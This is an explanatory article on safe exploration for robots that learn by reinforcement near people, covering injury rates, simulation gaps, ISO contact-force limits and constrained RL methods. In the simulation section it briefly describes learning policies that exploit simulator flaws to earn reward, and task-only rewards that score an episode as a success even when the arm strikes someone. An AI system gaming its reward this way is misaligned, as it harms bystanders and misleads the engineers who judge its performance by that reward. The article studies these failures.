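# Safe exploration for robots that learn near people

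## What makes learning by trial and error dangerous when people are near?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without serious harm. It belongs to both machine learning and robotics, and it is hardest where the two meet. A program can lose a video game a million times while learning without harming anyone. A robot that learns beside people also has to make mistakes before it gets good, but its mass and speed mean that those mistakes can injure someone.

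### A robot arm at a shared table

Suppose a robot arm bolted to one end of a long table has to put cups into a rack. At the other end, a person sorts cutlery and occasionally reaches across for a spoon. The arm learns its movements through reinforcement learning (RL) instead of having an engineer program them. In RL, a robot tries actions and adjusts toward those that earn more reward.

An action here is one small command to the motors, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The reward is a number, say 1 when a cup ends up in the rack and 0 otherwise. The policy is the learned rule that chooses the next action from what the robot senses, mostly camera images and joint angles. An episode is one attempt at the task. A reset then returns the cup, the rack and the arm to a starting state, and a person often does this by hand.

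At first the policy is little better than chance, and most episodes earn no reward. Eventually a cup lands in the rack. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to that success more likely in similar situations, and the next episode starts from a slightly better policy. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as the sum of γ^t · r_t over all time steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

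Learning by trial and error works only if the arm sometimes does something new. If it always repeats the first grip that succeeds, it will never find a quicker one. So the algorithm includes exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the robot takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best record. Another common scheme adds random noise to each movement. Neither scheme accounts for danger. García and Fernández call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions", and Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) gives random exploration as a reason learning robots are hard to use in the real world.

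Cleverer exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an agenda-setting paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points out that a strategy that explores consistently over many steps could do more damage than random movements. On the shared table, random two-centimetre errors tend to cancel out, but a robot that consistently tries sweeping the far end first will keep moving towards the person sitting there.

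### A dropped cup and a struck hand

A robot arm learning to handle cups will drop some. A dropped cup is a task failure. The episode earns no reward and someone has to sweep up, but the algorithm learns from it. Striking a person's hand is a harmful failure, which calls for a different standard. (Not every touch counts as harm, since safety engineers permit contact below certain limits of force and pressure.) *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction between sub-optimal and catastrophic actions. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes catastrophic failures as orders of magnitude worse than ordinary ones.

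A reward for the task alone does not reflect this difference. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot that must carry a box without breaking a vase or bumping into people. If the reward depends only on moving the box, it is the same whether or not the robot does either. Real systems often use rewards of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained 16 two-armed robots with a reward of 1 when an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, an episode at the shared table in which the arm knocks the person's wrist and then racks the cup scores 1, while one in which the arm holds back to spare the wrist and runs out of time scores 0.

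Subtracting a large penalty whenever the arm hits someone helps, but the penalty comes only after the blow. Saunders and colleagues argue that a model-free learner, meaning one with no internal model for predicting consequences, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. They also tested heavy penalties in the video game Pong, where the learner was penalized for entering a forbidden zone of the screen but not blocked from it. Violations became rare but never stopped, because the learner kept forgetting how bad the zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Pong is very different from controlling a robot arm, and the experiment dates from 2017, so the rate of forgetting may not carry over. The argument that the learner must first try the action does not depend on the age of the algorithm.

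A deeper problem with trial and error near people is that some injuries cannot be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) analyze irreversible mistakes in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Most exploration methods with mathematical guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state, some policy leads back to any other state, so the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before the robot had explored much. Their example is a learning helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. The cup on the table is close enough to ergodic because a reset replaces it, but a reset cannot heal a broken finger.

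Harm can also become unavoidable some time before it happens. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. In their simulated gas turbine, many states with a good current reward were supercritical. The arm is in such a state when it swings at full speed with a hand five centimetres away. It has touched nothing yet, but no command will stop it in time. The action that made the collision unavoidable came several steps earlier and may have looked harmless.

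### How often a rare action comes up

Robots act many times a second, so even a small probability of harm per action can lead to frequent harm. Suppose the arm takes five actions a second and one in 10,000 is harmful. It would then take a harmful action about every 33 minutes on average, or about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. The chance of getting through even one hour without a harmful action would be about one in six.

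In general, the average time between harmful actions is 1/(f × p) seconds, where f is the number of actions per second and p is the probability that an action is harmful. Five actions per second is a modest rate. The policy in *ReF-HIL* (2026), a method for robot learning with human corrections, issues ten motion commands per second, and the robots of Wang and colleagues run at 30 per second.

| Actions per second | Average gap if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Average gap if 1 in 1,000,000 is harmful |
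|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 minutes | 56 hours |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 30 | 5.6 minutes | 9 hours |

These figures are too simple because they treat every action as a separate draw with the same odds. Commands a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and many policies produce them in batches, so the bottom row overstates the number of independent chances. The person also isn't always within reach. If a hand is in range only a tenth of the time, the gap between harmful actions at five actions a second grows from 33 minutes to about five and a half hours, which is still more than one harmful action per shift. Limiting the arm to one harmful action in a 2,000-hour working year, at the same speed and with someone always in range, would require a rate of one in 36 million.

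Harmful actions become more frequent as more robots learn at once. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pool their attempts to improve one shared policy. If each robot took five actions a second and one action in 10,000 was harmful, a fleet of that size would produce a harmful action about every 21 seconds.

Good task performance is far from these numbers. In the same paper, policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five handling tasks, with 120 trials per task. The best result, one failure in 120 attempts, is excellent for packing phones, but nobody would let a robot near a person if it caused injuries that often.

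### Why not make the mistakes in simulation?

Much robot learning already happens in simulation, where a crash hurts no one and breaks nothing, and engineers can run thousands of virtual robots at once. But robots can't make all of their mistakes there because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the physical world.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap between simulation and reality to many sources. Simulators typically treat robot links as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. They reduce contact between surfaces to a few points. They rarely include the battery, so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one. A learning algorithm makes these errors worse because it searches for whatever earns reward, which can include exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The paper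 warns that moving a policy that relies on such flaws onto a real robot can endanger people nearby.

The performance gap measures how much a policy's results differ between simulation and reality, as the absolute difference between its expected return in each. This measure can miss harm to people near the robot because return counts only reward. If a robot is rewarded only for racking cups, its policy can rack the same number in simulation and in reality, and so have a gap of zero, even if it hits people's hands in only one of them.

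People are also the hardest thing to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that engineers usually give a simulated person predefined motions and some basic reactions to the robot. A policy may learn to exploit flaws in these motions and reactions. Saunders and colleagues judged accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, partly because people change their behaviour in response to the machine. After a few days, the person at the table will notice that the arm pauses between cups and will start reaching across during the pause. A simulated person on a fixed script never does this, so the arm gets no practice in responding to it.

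Simulation can prevent many early mistakes, but present evidence suggests that robots must still do the last part of their learning in the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, and a decade of better simulators has not removed that need.

### Robots that keep learning after installation

Simulation would matter less if the learning ended before the robot came near people. Engineers could train the arm in a fenced cell, freeze the policy and then install it at the table. This plan cleanly separates training time, when the policy is still changing through trial and error, from deployment time, when the robot is in ordinary use.

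Many researchers now want robots to keep learning while they work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that even the most capable object-handling policies are well short of human reliability. Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed set of training data covers what a robot will meet across homes, shops and workplaces, with new objects, new preferences and rare kinds of failure, so they let their 16 robots keep learning as they worked. In a four-hour run, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, and a central computer sent out a revised policy after every 50 training steps. On long tasks such as brewing tea and packing shoes, the average score rose to 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only to copy human demonstrations.

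The periods can be hard to tell apart, because a robot's behaviour can change with experience even when its policy's parameters stay fixed. *VLRLA* (2026), for example, feeds a robot's recent attempts and rewards back in as context for its next action.

It is unclear how much danger this adds. A robot that starts from a competent policy explores far less wildly than a beginner, so its rate of harmful actions should be much lower. But it runs for thousands of hours instead of a few dozen, among people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Saunders and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour when it fine-tunes a policy copied from careful human demonstrations.

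### Where "safe exploration" comes from

Hans and colleagues at Siemens had used the phrase "safe exploration" in a paper title by 2008. They wanted to prevent damage to an industrial plant, so they used a backup policy that leads the system from a critical state to a safe one. Moldovan and Abbeel took the idea further in 2012. They call a policy δ-safe if an operator could recall the robot at a random moment and it would return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Determining whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case efficiently), so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check, although it slows exploration.

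García and Fernández then organised the field in 2015 by separating methods that change what the robot optimises from methods that change how it explores. They define safe RL as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included safe exploration in its list of problems and brought the term to a wider audience. More recently, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues tolerate poor performance while the robot learns but require the safety limit to hold in every episode.

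Early work mostly aimed to protect the machine. Its examples are turbines, helicopters and planetary rovers, and it hardly mentions bystanders. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) observed that most methods still left out human-robot interaction. People are harder to account for than joint limits or table edges. An engineer can write a joint limit as an equation in quantities that the robot controls, but the robot does not control where a person's hand goes next.

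A robot that starts with no knowledge can discover danger only by running into it, so methods for safe exploration add outside help. They fall into four families. Constrained reinforcement learning counts harmful events in a separate number, called the cost, and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping expected cost below a set limit. Shielding uses a separate program to check each action before the robot carries it out and replace any that it cannot show to be safe. Human intervention and resets rely on a person who watches the robot, takes control before something goes wrong and restores the scene afterwards. A curriculum orders the training from easier or safer conditions to harder or riskier ones, so that the robot makes its clumsiest attempts in simulation or in an empty room.

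## What counts as a safety violation when a robot can hit someone?

All four families of methods try to keep a robot within a limit, so someone has to decide what that limit is. For factory robots, engineers have set limits on the force and energy of contact, in newtons and joules. Researchers who train robots by trial and error usually count events such as collisions or falls instead. The same blow can be a violation by one measure but not the other.

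The physical limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It does not apply to robots in homes or on streets, though its principles may be useful there. ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, in 2025. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new edition adopted the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

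### Avoiding contact or softening it

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. The simplest version surrounds the robot with a light curtain that halts it when someone steps through. A more flexible version tracks the person and calculates how soon they could reach the robot, commonly assuming that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. If a robot arm needs half a second to detect a hand and stop, the hand can move 0.8 m, so the arm has to start responding while the hand is more than 0.8 m away.

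Power and force limiting lets a robot keep working with a person in reach, and even make contact, as long as the force, pressure or energy of any contact stays below injury limits.

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) measured how much work a robot loses under simple versions of both modes. They recorded six people doing table-top jobs such as stacking blocks, then simulated an arm working around them. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered at full speed. An arm that kept moving but never exceeded 0.25 m/s covered 38.5%. A robot that has to learn at a shared table would get very little practice under the first rule, which is a good reason to allow some contact and specify precisely how much.

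### From speed to force

How much force a hand can take depends on whether it can move away and how long the force lasts. In a free contact the hand recoils, while in a clamped contact it is trapped between the robot and something else, such as the table. Force spikes briefly in the first half-second of a contact as the moving robot hits the hand, and the robot may then keep pressing.

The limit for a hand is 140 N of sustained force, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 280 N for a brief spike. These figures appear in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), who note that ISO/TS 15066 adopted their table. A contact must also stay within a pressure limit of 190 to 300 N per square centimetre, depending on the part of the hand, because a corner can concentrate a modest force on a tiny area.

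The arm's effective mass is the inertia that a person would feel at the point of contact. It varies with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.261 kg for their arm, or about 4.3 kg. The energy of a blow is half the effective mass times the speed squared:

E = ½mv²

The energy is 0.134 J at 0.25 m/s and 2.15 J at 1 m/s, because quadrupling the speed multiplies the energy by sixteen.

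To turn energy into force, ISO's model treats flesh as a spring. A clamped hand cannot move away, so all of the energy goes into compressing it, and the peak force is the square root of twice the stiffness times the energy:

F = √(2kE)

DGUV gives the stiffness k of a hand as 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. At that stiffness, the slow blow peaks at 142 N and the fast one at 568 N.

A free hand absorbs less energy because it moves off with the robot. The calculation therefore replaces the robot's effective mass, m_R, with the reduced mass, m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_H is the effective mass of the hand. ISO's value for m_H is 0.6 kg, which makes the reduced mass 0.53 kg.

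| Speed of a 4.3 kg effective mass | Energy of the arm | Peak force on a clamped hand | Peak force on a free hand | Brief limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.134 J | 142 N | 50 N | 280 N |
| 1 m/s | 2.15 J | 568 N | 199 N | 280 N |

At 1 m/s, the same movement is acceptable if the hand is in the air but reaches twice the force limit if the hand is flat on the table. Thumm and colleagues list 0.49 J as the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand, from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, and the 1 m/s blow carries more than four times that. The slow blow is only just acceptable on a clamped hand, because if the arm kept pressing at 142 N for more than half a second, it would exceed the sustained limit by 2 N.

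In this model, the force on a clamped hand peaks about 12 milliseconds after first touch. A policy that issues a command every 100 milliseconds can't respond before that peak. Faster safety circuits do not help much either. Thumm and colleagues note that stopping on contact comes too late to soften the first spike and mainly limits the pressing that follows. To limit the first spike, the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

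How slowly the robot must move depends on which part of the body it hits. The last column below shows the results of the same formula for other parts of the body, using DGUV's limits and stiffness values.

| Body part | Sustained limit | Brief limit | Stiffness | Speed at which a blunt 4.3 kg blow reaches the brief limit, if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.11 m/s |
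| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 0.16 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.49 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 0.51 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 0.85 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 0.95 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 1.06 m/s |

The abdomen has a lower force limit than the hand but tolerates twice the speed, because soft tissue brings the arm to rest over a longer distance. The face gets no allowance for brief contact at all. (The constants for the face don't quite fit together: 65 N corresponds to about 0.03 J, while Thumm and colleagues list 0.11 J. The slow blow exceeds both.)

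DGUV advises laying out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head. That is practical in a factory cell with adult workers, but at a kitchen table, a child's face may be at the height of an adult's hand. If the robot cannot identify which part of the body is in its way, it has to assume that it could hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this assumption, combined with a crude estimate of the arm's mass and the assumption that any contact could clamp the person, can cut the permitted speed by more than 90%.

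### The dispute over the limits

The evidence for these limits is weaker than their precision suggests. DGUV traces the pressure limits to a study of 100 people and sets them at the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write that nobody had verified the existing limits on human subjects. That is consistent with the origin of the force limits but hard to reconcile with DGUV's account of the pressure limits. Behrens and Zimmermann also describe tests on more than 100 people that produced candidate replacements, but the 2025 standard kept the old values.

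Researchers also disagree about effective mass. ISO's rule calculates it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload, whatever the arm's pose. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that this is usually too cautious. Zanella and colleagues agree that it often is, but point out that in some poses the true effective mass is higher, so the rule permits a dangerous speed. Benzi and colleagues also object that the specification assumes a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues make the stronger case here, because the force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, before any rebound.

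Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found in *ISO/TS 15066* that a better mass estimate does not necessarily give a safer speed. They drove four commercial arms into a force gauge that stood in for a clamped hand. For a Franka Emika arm, ISO's rule gave a mass of 5.5 kg and a top speed of 0.40 m/s, while a full model of the arm's dynamics gave 2.9 kg and 0.55 m/s. Both speeds should have kept the force to about 280 N, but in the more central of two test positions the gauge read 289 N at the lower speed and 413 N at the higher one. Another maker's arm reached 427 N at only 0.28 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that engineers should not use the formula to predict such blows to the hand, so the 142 N and 568 N above are rough estimates that could be out by 100 N or more.

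The same experiment exposed an ambiguity in ISO/TS 15066, which distinguishes "transient" from "quasi-static" contact sometimes by whether the person can recoil and sometimes by how long the contact lasts. When many modern arms hit a clamped hand, they back off within a fraction of a second, so the contact is transient if judged by duration but quasi-static if judged by whether the person can recoil. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses the lenient definition, counting an impact as transient even if the body part is constrained, provided that the robot does not clamp it. For the Franka arm, a lenient reading permitted a speed of 1.29 m/s and a stricter one 0.40 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the higher speed because they expected it to overload the gauge, which could take 500 N.

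The ISO limits assume blunt contact, so their most serious gap is sharp objects. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped metal wedges, corners and thin sheets onto pig claws (351 tests) and chicken drumsticks (117 tests) as stand-ins for clamped human hands. From these tests, Thumm and colleagues derived energy limits of 0.05 J for a wedge, 0.02 J for a corner and 0.11 J for a sheet. The 4.3 kg arm exceeds all three at 0.25 m/s, and would have to slow to about 0.1 m/s to meet the corner limit. Human skin may be more vulnerable than these tests suggest, because slaughterhouse processing toughens pig skin.

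Thumm and colleagues argue that even a light robot moving at 0.25 m/s can injure someone with a sharp tool. They object to a reduced-speed mode in the 2024 draft, which follows a popular rule of thumb by treating any contact below that speed as safe. By the spring formula, a robot with an effective mass above about 17 kg would also exceed the short-term limit for a clamped hand at 0.25 m/s, even with a blunt surface.

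A hand that is free to move can withstand much faster impacts than one that is pinned. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and Elshani, 2024) tested a pig's foot that could swing away on a pendulum, and according to Thumm and colleagues, critical skin injuries appeared only at 5 to 20 times the speed. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,080 glancing blows and found 80 skin cuts at an angle of 70 degrees and 27 at 45 degrees. Neither finding helps if the hand is flat on the table, and an arm that racks cups will eventually hold a broken one with sharp edges.

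### What learning researchers count

Few of these quantities are easy to record while a robot learns. A simulator can calculate contact forces, but contact is one of the things it models less accurately, and a real arm may have no sensor where it touches someone. Papers on robot learning therefore tend to use simpler measures.

The most general measure of safety violations is cost per episode, where the researcher decides which events add to the cost and by how much. A common choice is one point for every step the robot spends in a forbidden state. Under that rule, at ten steps a second, an arm that rests lightly on someone's forearm for three seconds has a cost of 30, while an arm that fractures a knuckle and bounces off within a single step has a cost of 1.

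Collision counts avoid this problem but treat all collisions alike, so a touch at 0.25 m/s counts as much as a blow at 1 m/s. They may also include collisions with furniture. For walking robots, researchers often count falls. A fall is a reasonable sign of poor control, but whether it hurts anyone depends on who is standing beside the robot.

The intervention rate is the share of robot steps during which a human has taken control. It reflects what a supervisor feared would happen, and it goes down if the robot improves or if the supervisor stops paying attention. Researchers working on robots that move through crowds also count intrusions into personal space, when the robot comes closer to someone than a chosen distance. This records near misses and behaviour that people find unpleasant, which a force gauge cannot detect.

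These measures are useful for comparing two learning methods on the same task, but none can be converted into newtons without knowing the speed, the effective mass, the shape of the surface and the part of the body. If a paper reports zero violations, the robot stayed within that paper's own limit, which may be much looser or stricter than ISO's.

### Four strengths of promise

Even with a perfect measure of harm, "the robot stays within the limit" can mean several things. Let C be the total cost in an episode, d its budget, and δ a small permitted probability of failure. Let c_t be the cost at step t and ℓ the limit for a single step.

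| Promise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| On average | The expected value of C is at most d |
| Per episode, with high probability | C is at most d with probability at least 1 − δ |
| At every step | c_t is at most ℓ at every step, if people and robot move as a model predicts |
| Under worst-case assumptions | c_t is at most ℓ at every step, for every movement within a stated range |

Constrained reinforcement learning, whose standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), usually limits only an average, which can hide a severe blow. Suppose the 4.3 kg arm hits a clamped hand nine times at 0.25 m/s and once at 1 m/s. The average energy is 0.34 J, below the 0.49 J limit, and the average peak force is 185 N, below the 280 N limit, but the fastest hit has a peak force of 568 N.

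Counting only the blows that exceed the limit is better, but a budget on the average number per episode still permits some of them. If the arm attempts 200 episodes in a shift and the budget is 0.05 such blows per episode, a policy that hits someone too hard once every 25 episodes averages 0.04. It meets the budget with eight such blows a shift.

That policy also meets a guarantee of the second kind if δ is 5%, since 96% of its episodes are free of such blows. Tightening δ to 0.1% would allow one bad episode in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of at least one bad episode in a five-shift week of 1,000 episodes would still be about 63%, assuming that episodes are independent. A 95% guarantee for the whole week would be far stronger than a 95% guarantee for each episode, because it would require a failure rate of about one episode in 20,000.

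A safety guarantee that holds at every step removes the budget for violations, so the robot cannot make up for one hard blow with many gentle episodes. The guarantee depends on how well the robot's model predicts what happens next. If the model predicts that a person's hand will keep moving towards the cutlery, but the person turns back for a dropped spoon, the guarantee no longer applies.

The worst-case version replaces the single prediction with a range. Thumm and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind, and their arm stayed within its force limits in tests. They assume that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, that the error and delay in tracking the person stay within known bounds, and that the robot has a map of everything it could clamp someone against. Like most work on power and force limiting, theirs also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact.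 Within these assumptions, the person can move in any way.

People who are concentrating on something else do move their hands into a robot's path. If a free hand moving at 1.6 m/s meets the 4.3 kg arm moving toward it at 0.25 m/s, they close at 1.85 m/s, and the formula gives 368 N, well over the limit for brief contact. Slowing the arm further would not solve the problem, because a person can also run into a robot that is standing still. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot can do to remain safe in that case, since limiting its own motion is not enough.

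## Can a robot be trained to stay within a limit on harm while it learns?

Constrained reinforcement learning includes the limit on harm in the learning problem. In its standard form, it guarantees only that the final policy's average harm stays within the limit. Newer methods extend this guarantee to every policy the robot uses during training, but they all require some information about the danger before the robot starts to move.

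### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a learning problem with two running scores. At each step t the robot receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

Here E means the expected value over many episodes, γ is the discount from before, and d is the budget for cost. At the shared table, the cost could be 1 for every step in which the gripper is within 10 cm of a hand, with a budget of 25 per episode. At ten steps a second, the arm may then spend 2.5 seconds of an average episode that close. (The examples below ignore the discount.)

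An engineer could get a similar effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each point of cost, but would have to guess how large the penalty should be. In a CMDP, the engineer sets the limit and the algorithm works out the penalty.

The formula constrains only the policy that solves the problem. Wendl and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the limit to hold in every episode. This can be written as J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n, where π_n is the policy the robot uses in episode n.

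### A price on cost

The most widely used way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. It multiplies cost by a weight λ, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of constraint violation. The algorithm then trains the policy on a single combined score:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training repeats three steps. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the average cost. The algorithm raises the price if that cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under budget, by the rule

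new λ = old λ + α(J_c − d), but never below zero

where α sets the size of the adjustment. It then changes the policy to increase the combined score at the new price.

Suppose the limit on harm is 25, λ starts at zero, α is 0.01, and five successive policies cause average harm of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 25.

| Policy | Average cost per episode | Excess over the budget | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
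| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.80 |

As the penalty per point of harm rises, some movements stop being worthwhile. For example, a short cut past the person's hand might earn 1 extra point of reward but add 2 points of harm. After the first batch, the penalty is 0.35, so the short cut's net value is 1 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.3 and the algorithm still favours it. After the second batch, the penalty is 0.6, so the net value falls to 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 and the policy starts to drop it.

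The fifth policy met the budget exactly, but the first four exceeded it. A paper that reported only the last row would leave out those violations. The average cost over the whole run was 41, which is also over budget. If each batch had 100 episodes, the arm spent about 34 minutes within 10 cm of a hand, compared with the 21 minutes the budget allowed.

Real training runs are seldom this tidy. The penalty weight λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it responds late. In the example, λ stands at 0.80 when the cost reaches 25, and it cannot fall until the cost drops below the limit. If 0.60 would have been enough, the policy becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs back over the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this overshoot. Using a method from control engineering,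 they made λ also respond to the size of the latest excess and to whether the cost is rising or falling, which damps the swings.

### From Safety Gym to the present

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep a robot from exceeding its limit on harm instead of penalizing it for doing so. Before each update, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and harm. It then picks the change that adds the most reward while keeping estimated harm within the limit. The changes have to be small because the estimates are accurate only for policies close to the current one. With perfect estimates, a policy that started within the limit would exceed it only slightly, if at all. Real estimates come from a limited batch of episodes, so their errors can take the policy further over the limit.

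Two years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. A simple robot drives to a goal among hazard zones and loose vases, and each step in a hazard zone or in collision with a vase adds 1 to its harm score. Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms brought the score close to the limit, while approximation errors left CPO above it on most tasks. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also ranked Lagrangian methods as the safest family, with CPO-based methods second, but robot arms trained with Lagrangian methods had trouble earning any reward.

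These rankings are based on averages, and the spread around those averages is large. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded costs from the training data on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a small car drives to a target.

| Method | Mean cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Cost at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
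| Lagrangian with the damping of Stooke and colleagues | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

All five methods, including the one with no constraint, would meet a cost budget of 25 on average. But with each of the first four, at least one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more. Of those four, the damped version had the lowest mean cost but the highest costs in its worst episodes. Sauté, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input, almost eliminated the cost on this task.

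By 2026 the problem was smaller but not solved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still describe existing Lagrangian methods as prone to oscillation and frequent violations. They add that the damped version is highly sensitive to its settings, which rarely carry over between tasks. Their own method estimates how changes in the policy affect the measured harm and corrects for it. In simulated tests it cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, which still leaves about a quarter of them in the best case.

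Part of that improvement comes from loosening the limit at first. Instead of forcing the cost down to the budget at once, Zhang and colleagues set a target that starts at the current cost and shrinks smoothly. For a policy with a steady initial cost of 60 and a budget of 25, the target at time t is

25 + 35(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed of tightening. The target is still about 51 when kt = 1 and 32 when kt = 3. This is a reasonable way to stabilize a simulation. At the shared table it would amount to a timetable of permitted violations.

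Another weakness of a single Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to safety violations during training, is that it treats a near miss in a cluttered corner the same as one in open space. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for every state. Training oscillates severely if this network is updated with the ordinary rule, so the method adds a quadratic penalty for violations and trains the network towards a steadier target. It outperformed earlier methods on both safety and reward, but the multipliers still have to be learned from experience.

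### Learning the cost by incurring it

The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that the robot learns which actions are unsafe by taking them. Saunders and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties. In the worked example, λ rises above zero only because the first policy kept the gripper near a hand for six seconds per episode. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that such methods are unsuitable for learning on real robots because they produce a safe policy only at the end of training.

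Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration without prior knowledge is generally an ill-posed problem. For example, a robot arm that knows nothing about its surroundings could be in a kitchen where someone's hand is to its left, or in one where the hand is to its right. Whether it first moves left or right, it will hit the hand in one of the two kitchens. No algorithm can prevent this, because the arm has to move before it can collect the data that would tell the kitchens apart.

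A robot can learn from near misses if the limit applies to entering a zone around a person's hand, say 10 cm deep, instead of to touching the hand. SoNIC, a 2024 method for robots that move through crowds, uses a version of this idea. It widens the zone around a pedestrian when its predictions of that person's path have been unreliable, and counts intrusions toward the limit. A zone helps only if it is deep enough that the robot's worst early mistakes stop short of the person. An arm moving at 1 m/s crosses 10 cm in a tenth of a second, which is a single step for a policy that acts ten times a second.

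The other methods give the robot the missing knowledge before it starts learning. This can be a cautious policy that someone already trusts, a formula for where the robot must not go, or a starting policy that already stays within the limit on harm.

### SOOPER

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious fallback policy that engineers have trained in simulation or from recorded data. This policy does the task safely but poorly, while a second policy learns to do it better. The hard part is deciding at every step whether to let the learning policy keep acting.

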